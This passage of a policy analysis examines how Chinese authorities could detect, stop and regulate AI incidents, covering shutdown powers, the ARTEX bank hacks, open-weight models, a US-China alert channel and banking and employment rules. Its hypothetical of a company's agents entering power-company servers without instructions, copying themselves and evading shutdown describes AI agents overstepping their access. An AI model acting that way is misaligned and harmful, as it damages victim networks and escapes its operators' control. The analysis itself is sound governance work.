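The company's engineers are best placed to stop the agents because they can end the programs, disconnect the servers and cancel the passwords the agents used. The victims can block the company's addresses, but an agent that has copied itself or left a program running on a victim's server might continue from there. If the company refuses to act or can't be reached, the police could intervene because of the suspected crime. After issuing a public warning, the authorities can also suspend business, production or transport where the law allows. The Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council approve temporary limits on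 network communications in a particular area, but only for major threats to public order, and the national plan classifies cyber incidents as accidents.

None of these provisions specifies what shutting down an AI system involves. An official who orders the Hangzhou company to "stop the AI" could mean the 300 agents, every agent the company runs, or the model behind them, which thousands of other customers may be using for harmless work. Stopping only the 300 agents would do the least damage, but it might leave a second group of faulty agents running. Choosing between these options requires knowledge of the system that the provincial official on duty overnight probably lacks.

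Command is also difficult because the national plan makes local governments responsible for most emergencies in their areas, as Zhejiang would be for a flood in Zhejiang. In this case, the agents are in Zhejiang, but the damage is in Shanghai, Beijing and wherever the electricity company operates. When an emergency crosses provincial borders, the plan allows the provinces to respond jointly or the authority above them to take over, which here would mean the central leadership. The CAC would presumably coordinate, but nobody has publicly appointed an official to take command of an AI incident as soon as it spreads to another province.

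Many smaller intrusions might be even harder to handle. If the agents entered 40 small companies in ten provinces and did a little damage at each, every company would grade its own incident as minor. No provincial office would have to alert the CAC within the hour, even though the combined incident was serious. Reports to the national hotline might reveal the pattern if someone compared them in time and recognised the same agents in each.

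Failed attempts raise a similar problem. Under the CAC's definition, an incident must have caused harm, so the Hangzhou company would have no clear duty to report agents that tried and failed to guess the electricity company's passwords. Yet this kind of report would be the most useful, because other companies running the same model could restrict their agents before they caused harm.

Under the national plan, the authority that starts an emergency response also declares it over. Local authorities must then assess the effects and losses. After an especially major emergency, a State Council team or authorised departments must also establish the cause and who was responsible, and propose improvements. But the plan doesn't require the company to wait for any findings or test the agents before restarting them.

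### Software that nobody can recall

All this assumes that the agents run on computers whose owner is known and can be told to stop. An attack on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 didn't meet that condition. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the breaches had exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. Officials suspected that the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese AI agent that searches computer networks for weaknesses. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reported that the American security company CrowdStrike then confirmed that the attacker had used ARTEX, and found that the attacker, a Chinese speaker, had also used Anthropic's Claude.

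ARTEX's developer, known as Autumn-27 on the code-sharing site GitHub, had published it earlier in the year so that organisations could test their own security. On 8 October, the day before the leadership published its guidelines, the developer announced that the project would become closed source because of the misuse. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) adds that there would be no more public versions or maintenance, and that the GitHub page had come down. The developer denied responsibility for illegal use.

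The developer reacted fairly quickly, about a week after the attacks became public. However, closing the source affects only future versions, so anyone who had already downloaded ARTEX could keep using it, change it and pass it on. The decision was still worth making because it made the tool harder for newcomers to find and stopped its improvement, but it wouldn't have interrupted an attack in progress.

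ARTEX connects to outside language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, so the companies that run these models might be able to stop an attack even if ARTEX's developer can't. CrowdStrike's findings, which Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes from another news site, suggest this would have been difficult. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, probably through a reseller. DeepSeek might have seen only the reseller's account, with the attacker's requests mixed in with other customers'. It could have blocked the reseller, but V4.1-Flash is open-weight, so the attacker could have switched to another company's copy or rented a computer to run one.

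After a model's weights are public, emergency responders can still ask download sites to remove them, block the addresses that attacks come from, and repair the weaknesses the model exploits. They can also ask cloud companies to stop running the model, which would matter most for a very large one such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because few people own enough computing power to run it themselves. These steps reduce the number of people who can use the model, but they don't stop someone who already has a copy and suitable computers. Responders can therefore reliably stop a dangerous open-weight model only before its developer publishes the weights.

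The Chinese government seems to have played a small part in the ARTEX case. On 8 October, a day after CrowdStrike said the suspect was most likely a 26-year-old in China, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told reporters that the ministry was not familiar with the case and that China opposed hacking. The developer presented the closure as a personal decision, and there is no public sign that a Chinese agency ordered it. The CAC's deadlines would have helped little, because they apply to operators in China and the damaged networks belonged to banks in South Korea.

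### When switching off does harm

Even when the authorities can switch a system off, doing so may hurt the people who rely on it. Suppose a group of hospitals uses AI to pick out urgent cases from 1,000 emergency scans a day. Normally 50 are urgent and the AI finds nearly all of them, but after a faulty update it misses 15. If the hospitals switch it off, their radiologists can read 600 scans by the evening and must leave 400 until the next day. If the urgent cases are spread evenly, those 400 scans will include 20 of them, compared with the 15 that the faulty AI misses.

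If a day's delay is as bad as a missed case, the hospitals should leave the faulty AI running. A missed case is probably worse, so the comparison is close. But if the hospitals had kept enough radiologists on call to read 900 scans, only five urgent cases would wait, and switching the AI off would clearly be right. Stopping an AI system safely therefore depends on staff the hospital may have hoped to replace with AI, and it has to hire and train them before anything goes wrong.

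Restoring the previous version of the AI would be better than either choice, if the hospitals have kept it and the update caused the fault. They could also keep the AI running while doctors read the scans it had marked as harmless, starting with the patients who looked most ill. A shutdown order that didn't allow either option would do unnecessary harm.

The national plan partly recognises the problem. After a public warning, officials are supposed to keep public facilities running safely as well as suspend dangerous activities, and several agencies have to keep electricity and communications working. The plan doesn't deal with hospitals or power companies whose staff can no longer do the work without AI. It asks for "smart" emergency systems to help with monitoring, communication and decisions, and officials who come to rely on these would need another way to work if the AI in them failed.

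AI Plus makes it harder every year to switch off a failing AI system, because each successful use of AI in an essential service gives people another reason to keep it running. A mayor can turn off a pilot project that controls a few traffic lights with little disruption, but once the same system controls the lights of the whole city, the mayor first needs police officers at the junctions to direct traffic.

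### The channel between Beijing and Washington

An AI incident can also spread from one country to another, and if those countries are China and the United States, officials may mistake an accident for an attack. In September 2026 the two governments agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and to hold a new round of talks by the end of November, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, described the proposal for this channel as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. The official statements after Xi's visit to the White House are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" for AI.

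Wang Zhiyuan, a Chinese commentator, suggests that the agreement grew out of an incident in which an AI error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese cargo ship. CNN reported the incident on 18 September, and senior trade negotiators from both countries met in New York two days later. The timing suggests a link, but Wang acknowledges that neither government has connected the two events. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, which would be the more obvious way to prevent a clash at sea.

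The channel could be useful if the Hangzhou company's agents had entered an American power company's servers. A Chinese official could explain that the intrusion was an accident, identify the addresses it came from and report when the agents had stopped. American officials might not believe this, but they would have something to check before blaming the Chinese army. They could also send technical details to help the Hangzhou company find agents it had missed.

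By early December there was no public evidence that the incident channel was operating. In late September Wang described it as still a concept, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge on the American side and no Chinese body publicly assigned to answer. The two sides hadn't settled who would decide whether an incident was a serious threat to national security. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to keep in touch through the AI dialogue and other means, but he gave no details about the channel in Xinhua's report.

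Bessent said on 10 November that the governments had agreed to establish the channel, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the wider dialogue, including exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the channel's staffing and the next steps after an alert were not public. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November with their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

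The governments may have made arrangements in private, and two months is not long to set up such a channel. But without an agreed threshold, each government can decide for itself what is serious, and a company's embarrassing accident may never qualify. The ARTEX attacks might not have qualified either, and because the victims were in South Korea, the main government that needed to know would have been Seoul, not Beijing or Washington.

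### Signs that China is ready

Published results from a drill would be the best evidence that emergency response works. Zhang Hongshi, the provincial academy head, was still calling for such drills in December 2026, which suggests they were not yet routine. A useful drill might present a company's night staff with a group of agents that have started entering other organisations' test servers, without telling the staff what is wrong. The organisers could then publish how long the staff took to notice, how many agents were still running after the first attempt to stop them, and when each authority received its report. A drill that led officials to change a procedure would be more convincing than one in which everything went well.

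The leadership could also name a commander for AI emergencies. The natural place to do this would be a specialised AI plan under the national emergency plan, which would also make somebody responsible for drills. The plan would have to specify who can order a company to stop its agents when an incident crosses provincial borders, what happens if the CAC, the police and a health authority disagree, and who must approve a restart. Giving companies a telephone number for an official with this authority would help them more than another general request for emergency response.

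Shutdown procedures need their own tests, especially in hospitals, power companies and transport. An operator could switch off its AI for a few hours on a quiet day and record what staff couldn't do without it. The test should include restarting the system, because a company that has never practised restarting it may hesitate to turn it off. If regulators required such tests before an essential service could depend on AI, they would also learn which services no longer had staff who could do the work without it.

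The channel with the United States would be easy to test. Each government could send the other a practice alert at an unannounced time and publish how long someone with the authority to act took to answer.

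## Which bodies must act, and with what legal force

The October sentence cannot create any duty for companies until someone writes a binding rule. Suppose the leadership wanted every AI developer to notify the government within a day if a model in training became good at breaking into computer networks. Officials could impose that duty in several ways, which differ in speed and in the penalties they allow.

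### From a sentence to a duty

The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee could put the duty in a law. Only a law can provide for detention, and a law can also divide work between ministries, which can't give each other orders. The State Council could act sooner by issuing an administrative regulation, which could authorize heavy fines or the closure of a business.

A ministry rule is quicker still, and the CAC used this form to regulate recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. But a ministry needs a basis in a law or a State Council decision before it can add to companies' duties. The only penalties it can set on its own authority are warnings, public criticism and limited fines, so for anything harsher it has to rely on penalties in existing laws.

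Officials could also write a mandatory national standard specifying which hacking test a developer must run and what score it must report. Enforcing such a standard requires a law. Under the Cybersecurity Law, for example, companies can't sell key network equipment or specialised security products until a qualified body has certified or tested them. Sellers who skip this step forfeit their illegal gains and can be fined up to five times that amount, and in severe cases they can lose their business licence. A language model doesn't obviously belong in either category, so officials would have to extend the scheme to cover language models.

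A provincial plan mainly affects people whom the province employs or pays. Zhejiang could tell its public hospitals to practise switching off their AI, or refuse subsidies to developers that don't publish their test results, but it couldn't use a plan to fine developers for withholding them. To impose fines, its provincial congress would have to pass a local regulation, which wouldn't apply to a developer in Beijing.

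### The Cybersecurity Law

The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the closest thing the three systems have to a legal basis. According to the US Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the 14-article amendment increased fines, extended the law's reach abroad and added an article on AI. That article, Article 20, commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms. It also covers strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision" (加强风险监测评估和安全监管), in the English translation of the National People's Congress text, and ends by promoting AI's "application and healthy development".

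The article is in a chapter on support and promotion, and it requires "the state" to act. It doesn't mention developers, and none of the law's penalties applies to a breach of it. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* quotes slightly different wording from the legislature's deliberations. That wording ended with AI's healthy development and didn't mention its application, so the final text gives a little more weight to spreading the technology.

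The CAC could still cite Article 20 as the legal basis for a ministry rule requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities. NPC Observer lists the CAC's Party counterpart, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, as one of the amendment's two principal drafters, so the CAC also helped shape the wording.

Other parts of the law already bind companies that use AI. Network operators must protect their systems, keep logs for at least six months and prepare emergency plans. Operators of critical infrastructure must also test their security every year and hold regular drills. A company that neglects its basic duties first faces an order to correct the problem, a warning and possibly a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. If the neglect causes critical infrastructure to lose its main functions, the fine rises to 2 million to 10 million yuan (at most about $1.5 million), and the managers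 responsible can each be fined up to 1 million yuan.

The penalties for content are harsher in that they can go beyond fines. An operator that fails to remove prohibited information can also be fined up to 10 million yuan, but in the gravest cases the authorities must also suspend its business, close its website or app, or revoke its licence. The article on neglected security duties has no such sanctions. Under this law, a chatbot company could lose its licence for leaving prohibited posts online, while a company whose carelessness contributed to a citywide blackout would only be fined. This difference supports the control reading, although prosecutors and other regulators could use other laws against the second company.

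The law is also about networks, which limits what it can do about AI. It defines cybersecurity as the ability to keep networks running reliably and to protect their data. If a medical model recommends a dangerous dose over a network that is working perfectly, there has been no cybersecurity failure under this definition.

The law is harder to apply to intrusions by AI agents. It forbids anyone to break into other people's networks, and the police can fine an organisation up to 1 million yuan for doing so. But if a firm's agents break into a power company's network without instructions, the firm's lawyers could argue that it didn't "engage in" the intrusion. The law also bans supplying programs "specifically used" for attacks, and individuals who do so can be detained for up to 15 days. That ban might cover a tool made only for hacking, but probably not a general-purpose open-weight model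 that is good at hacking.

Enforcement so far has relied on these older, more specific duties. People's Daily illustrated the amended law with an ordinary privacy breach by a Beijing company, whose app collected data in the background and asked for unnecessary storage access when people used features such as uploading AI avatars. The cyberspace authorities ordered corrections, gave a warning and imposed a fine, citing the amended law and the personal information law.

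### Whether China will pass an AI law

Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025) linked the law's new AI article to a shift towards sector-specific rules in the absence of a single AI law. China still had no such law in November 2026, but the government had become keener to have one.

The State Council and the legislature's Standing Committee both published their annual legislative plans on 11 May 2026. The State Council wanted to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI, as quoted in Legal Daily. The Standing Committee was more cautious, telling the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting and saying it would schedule a review "as circumstances warrant" (视情安排审议). NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi promised on 31 July to speed up the AI Law, according to the technology site IT Home.

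On 3 November, less than a month after the leadership published the guidelines, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology said work on a "basic, comprehensive" law would accelerate. Caixin reports that Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. Wang gave no dates. Even the 14-article amendment to the Cybersecurity Law was on the legislature's annual plans for 2024 and 2025 before it passed, so a new law could easily take until 2028.

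Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in the Legal Daily interview that sector rules should come first and a general law later. Zhi's main reason is that AI in a hospital has little in common with AI in a factory, so a law covering everything could end up as empty principles. Short, narrow rules have already dealt with problems such as the misuse of face recognition, and court cases and local experiments will give the drafters of a general law more to work from. Zhi would delay the general law until its drafters understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well current regulation works.

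The point about different settings applies well to hospitals and banks but much less well to frontier models, because the same model can serve a bank, a hospital and a criminal, and before its release it belongs to no sector. If China relies only on sector rules, no regulator has a clear duty to examine such a model while its developer can still change it.

The duties to file algorithms, explain them and assess their safety now rest on ministry rules. Zhi wants to move these duties to a higher legal level in due course, so that they carry more authority and officials can enforce them better. Zhi would also define the separate responsibilities of AI developers, providers and users. A general law could do both, and could cover models that companies use only internally.

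Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, told the same newspaper that legislation should concentrate on a framework. It would set out the values and interests that everyone in the industry must consider, and settle who makes each kind of decision and by what procedure. The three systems lack these decision-making rules, since no document yet specifies who may delay a dangerous model or take command when an AI incident spreads between provinces.

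A general law might still do little for safety. Both legislative plans describe its subject as AI's "healthy development", and Zhi thinks the law should give prominence to encouraging innovation. Zhi also believes China already has the beginnings of a risk-control system covering every stage and use of AI. That assessment is generous, since the CAC's filing rules exempt models a company keeps to itself. It also fits poorly with the leadership's request three months later to "build" the three systems. If the drafters agree with Zhi, they may see little need to add more.

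### Who would do the work

There is no general law yet, so responsibility for the three systems has to be worked out from laws and policies on other subjects. The middle column of the table lists roles that official documents or actions establish, and the last column contains inferences.

| Body | Documented role | Likely part in the three systems |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Coordinates cybersecurity, including official warnings, incident plans and drills; runs the filing of generative AI services | The lead in all three for AI services open to the public |
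| MIIT | Oversees telecommunications and software; runs the main database of software flaws | Monitoring AI in industry and warning of technical faults |
| NDRC | Coordinates the October guidelines with the Party's financial and economic office; has announced work on an AI law | Planning, money and progress reports, with little role in an emergency |
| Ministry of Public Security | Polices networks; can detain and fine intruders | Investigating attacks by AI agents and stopping those responsible |
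| Ministry of State Security | Can require technical help from network operators in national security cases | Watching for foreign and political threats |
| Sector regulators | Draw up warning systems and incident plans for critical infrastructure in their own fields | Ordering banks, hospitals or power companies to stop using a faulty system |

The CAC has the strongest claim to lead because the Cybersecurity Law makes it responsible for overall coordination, but MIIT, the police and the sector regulators keep their own powers under the same law. CAICT, which tests models, is under MIIT, while TC260 works under the CAC's guidance. If the leadership wanted mandatory tests of frontier models, the CAC and MIIT could each reasonably claim the job.

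Their responsibilities already overlap on AI agents. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) translates a plan that eight agencies, led by MIIT, posted in January 2026. They wanted a system for classifying and grading agents, and ways to register them, verify their identities and manage their access. In May the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT proposed filing, testing and recalls for agents in sensitive sectors. A company selling an agent that runs both a factory's machines and its customer service might have to satisfy both schemes, unless the agencies merge them. All three agencies signed both documents, so they are at least used to working together.

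Even more bodies work on standards. The manufacturing plan assigns this work to at least five groups, including MIIT's own AI committee, a national committee on data and a special group on security standards for emerging technology. Specialists in chips and in data need different standards, but the groups could all overlook a danger that arises from a model, its data and its tools together, or each could write a slightly different test for it.

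Responsibility for warnings overlaps in practice. The law provides for the CAC to coordinate with other departments and issue unified cybersecurity warnings. But during the OpenClaw scare of March 2026, MIIT's database, the police ministry's notification centre and the CAC's own emergency team each published a warning within four days. The duplication did little harm because their advice was similar. In a faster emergency, one agency might tell hospitals to install an update while another told them to disconnect.

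### Detailed rules for banks

The National Financial Regulatory Administration, which supervises banks and insurers, has gone much further. On 18 June 2026 it issued 32 points on the safe development and use of AI. The American legal scholar Larry Catá Backer has published the full text.

A bank that wants a generative model to decide on loan applications must first get approval from its own risk management committee, because credit approval counts as high-risk. So do trading, insurance claims and anything that directly affects whether a customer gets a contract. The bank must also report the system to the regulator or a local office. If the model comes from outside the bank, its developer must already have filed it with the cyberspace authorities.

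Once the system is running, the bank must monitor it and have people supervise the important steps. It must decide in advance what would trigger an emergency shutdown, and keep a backup system or staff who can do the work by hand. If nobody can adequately explain how the model reaches its decisions, the model may only assist, and a person must make the final decision. The bank must keep its logs for at least as long as it stays in that line of business, which would let an investigator work out years later why it refused someone a loan.

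The regulator is also to set up its own monitoring, warning and response arrangements, review incidents, and assess its AI policies every year. It is concerned that banks' models could all choose the same investments and so make a market crash worse, a danger that no bank could see by watching only its own system.

The document is only "guiding opinions" and sets no fines, although the regulator promises to punish violations severely. Its force comes from the regulator's existing power over the banks, which are unlikely to ignore the body that licenses them. Backer thinks the document introduces nothing new and wasn't meant to, because its purpose is to apply general policy to one sector. This also makes it a useful comparison. The regulator was carrying out the AI Plus opinions and the Five-Year Plan, both of which contain the three systems, and it turned their general wording into instructions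 that bank staff could follow.

### A warning system for jobs

On 23 October, two weeks after the October guidelines, the State Council's General Office issued another set on AI and employment. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) summarises their 18 tasks in six areas, including new kinds of work, training, social security, and the rights of people who work alongside machines. The last area applies the earlier guidelines' three systems to the risk of unemployment. The government wants a way to assess how adopting AI will affect jobs, closer monitoring and early warning of job losses, and better ways to respond.

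If an insurer planned to replace 2,000 claims handlers with AI, the local labour office could learn of the plan from an assessment before the dismissals began. The office could then arrange training or press the insurer to spread the cuts over several years. Xinhua's summary mentions neither a number of job losses that would trigger a warning nor a penalty for employers that give no notice. Still, officials dealing with job losses have a whole document to work from, compared with one sentence for those responsible for dangerous AI systems.

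Neither document explains why its subject got this treatment, but some reasons are likely. Banks already had risk committees, as well as a regulator with local offices and the power to punish them. Labour officials already count the unemployed. Existing statistics would show a rise in bad loans or joblessness, whereas the government has no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Mass unemployment could also threaten growth and public order, which gives the leadership strong reasons to watch for it.

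This fits the growth reading fairly well, since the detailed tasks protect finance and employment. It also suggests that Chinese agencies can write practical instructions when it is clear which body is responsible and the kind of harm is familiar, which weakens the idea that their language about monitoring and warning is only for show.

Ministries need time to issue their plans. The manufacturing plan was ready four months after the State Council issued the AI Plus opinions, and the banking document took nearly ten months. If ministries worked at the same speed on the October sentence, their plans would appear between about February and August 2027. A lack of plans by early December 2026 would therefore have meant little, but a lack of plans by autumn 2027 would suggest that no ministry considered itself responsible for carrying out the sentence.

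### What officials stand to lose

Ministries and provinces may also be slow because their officials gain more from spreading AI than from checking it. The leadership threatened sanctions over waste but not over unsafe AI, and the NDRC didn't list neglect of safety among the faults to be corrected in its interview on the guidelines.

Targets also favor deployment over safety testing. The manufacturing plan calls for 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 500 typical uses and 1,000 model companies by 2027. On safety, the agencies want to "comprehensively enhance" governance but set no numerical target. Suppose a city official could delay a hospital's new AI system for three months of tests. The delay would certainly make this year's figures look worse. An accident is unlikely in any given year, may happen after the official has moved to another post, and could be blamed on the supplier, so even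 a sensible and fairly conscientious official might skip the tests.

The threat of punishment for buying useless systems may incidentally improve safety. It gives officials a reason to test a system before buying it, and a test may also reveal dangers. The threat won't help with a system that works well until someone misuses it.

Defenders of the guidelines could reasonably reply that the leadership didn't need to add a threat of punishment, because officials who neglect safety can already be punished. Under the Cybersecurity Law, staff of the CAC and other agencies face discipline if they neglect their duties, and so do those responsible for poorly protected government networks. If a network failure causes an industrial accident, the Work Safety Law applies, so a factory manager can still be blamed for a worker's death even if AI ran the faulty crane. Since 2017 the Party has made the head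 of each Party committee chiefly responsible for cybersecurity in that organisation. The October guidelines tell leading officials to hold a "correct view of political achievement", a phrase broad enough to use against a mayor who rushed out an unsafe showcase project.

These discipline rules work best when there is a victim, a known cause and an official who was responsible for preventing the harm. They would probably worry the director of a hospital where an untested system killed patients. With a dangerous model, the developer may be in one province and the victims in another or abroad, and no official can be punished for neglecting a test that no official had to run. Naming an agency to run the test would therefore do more than threatening harsher punishment, because the existing rules would then apply to that agency's staff.
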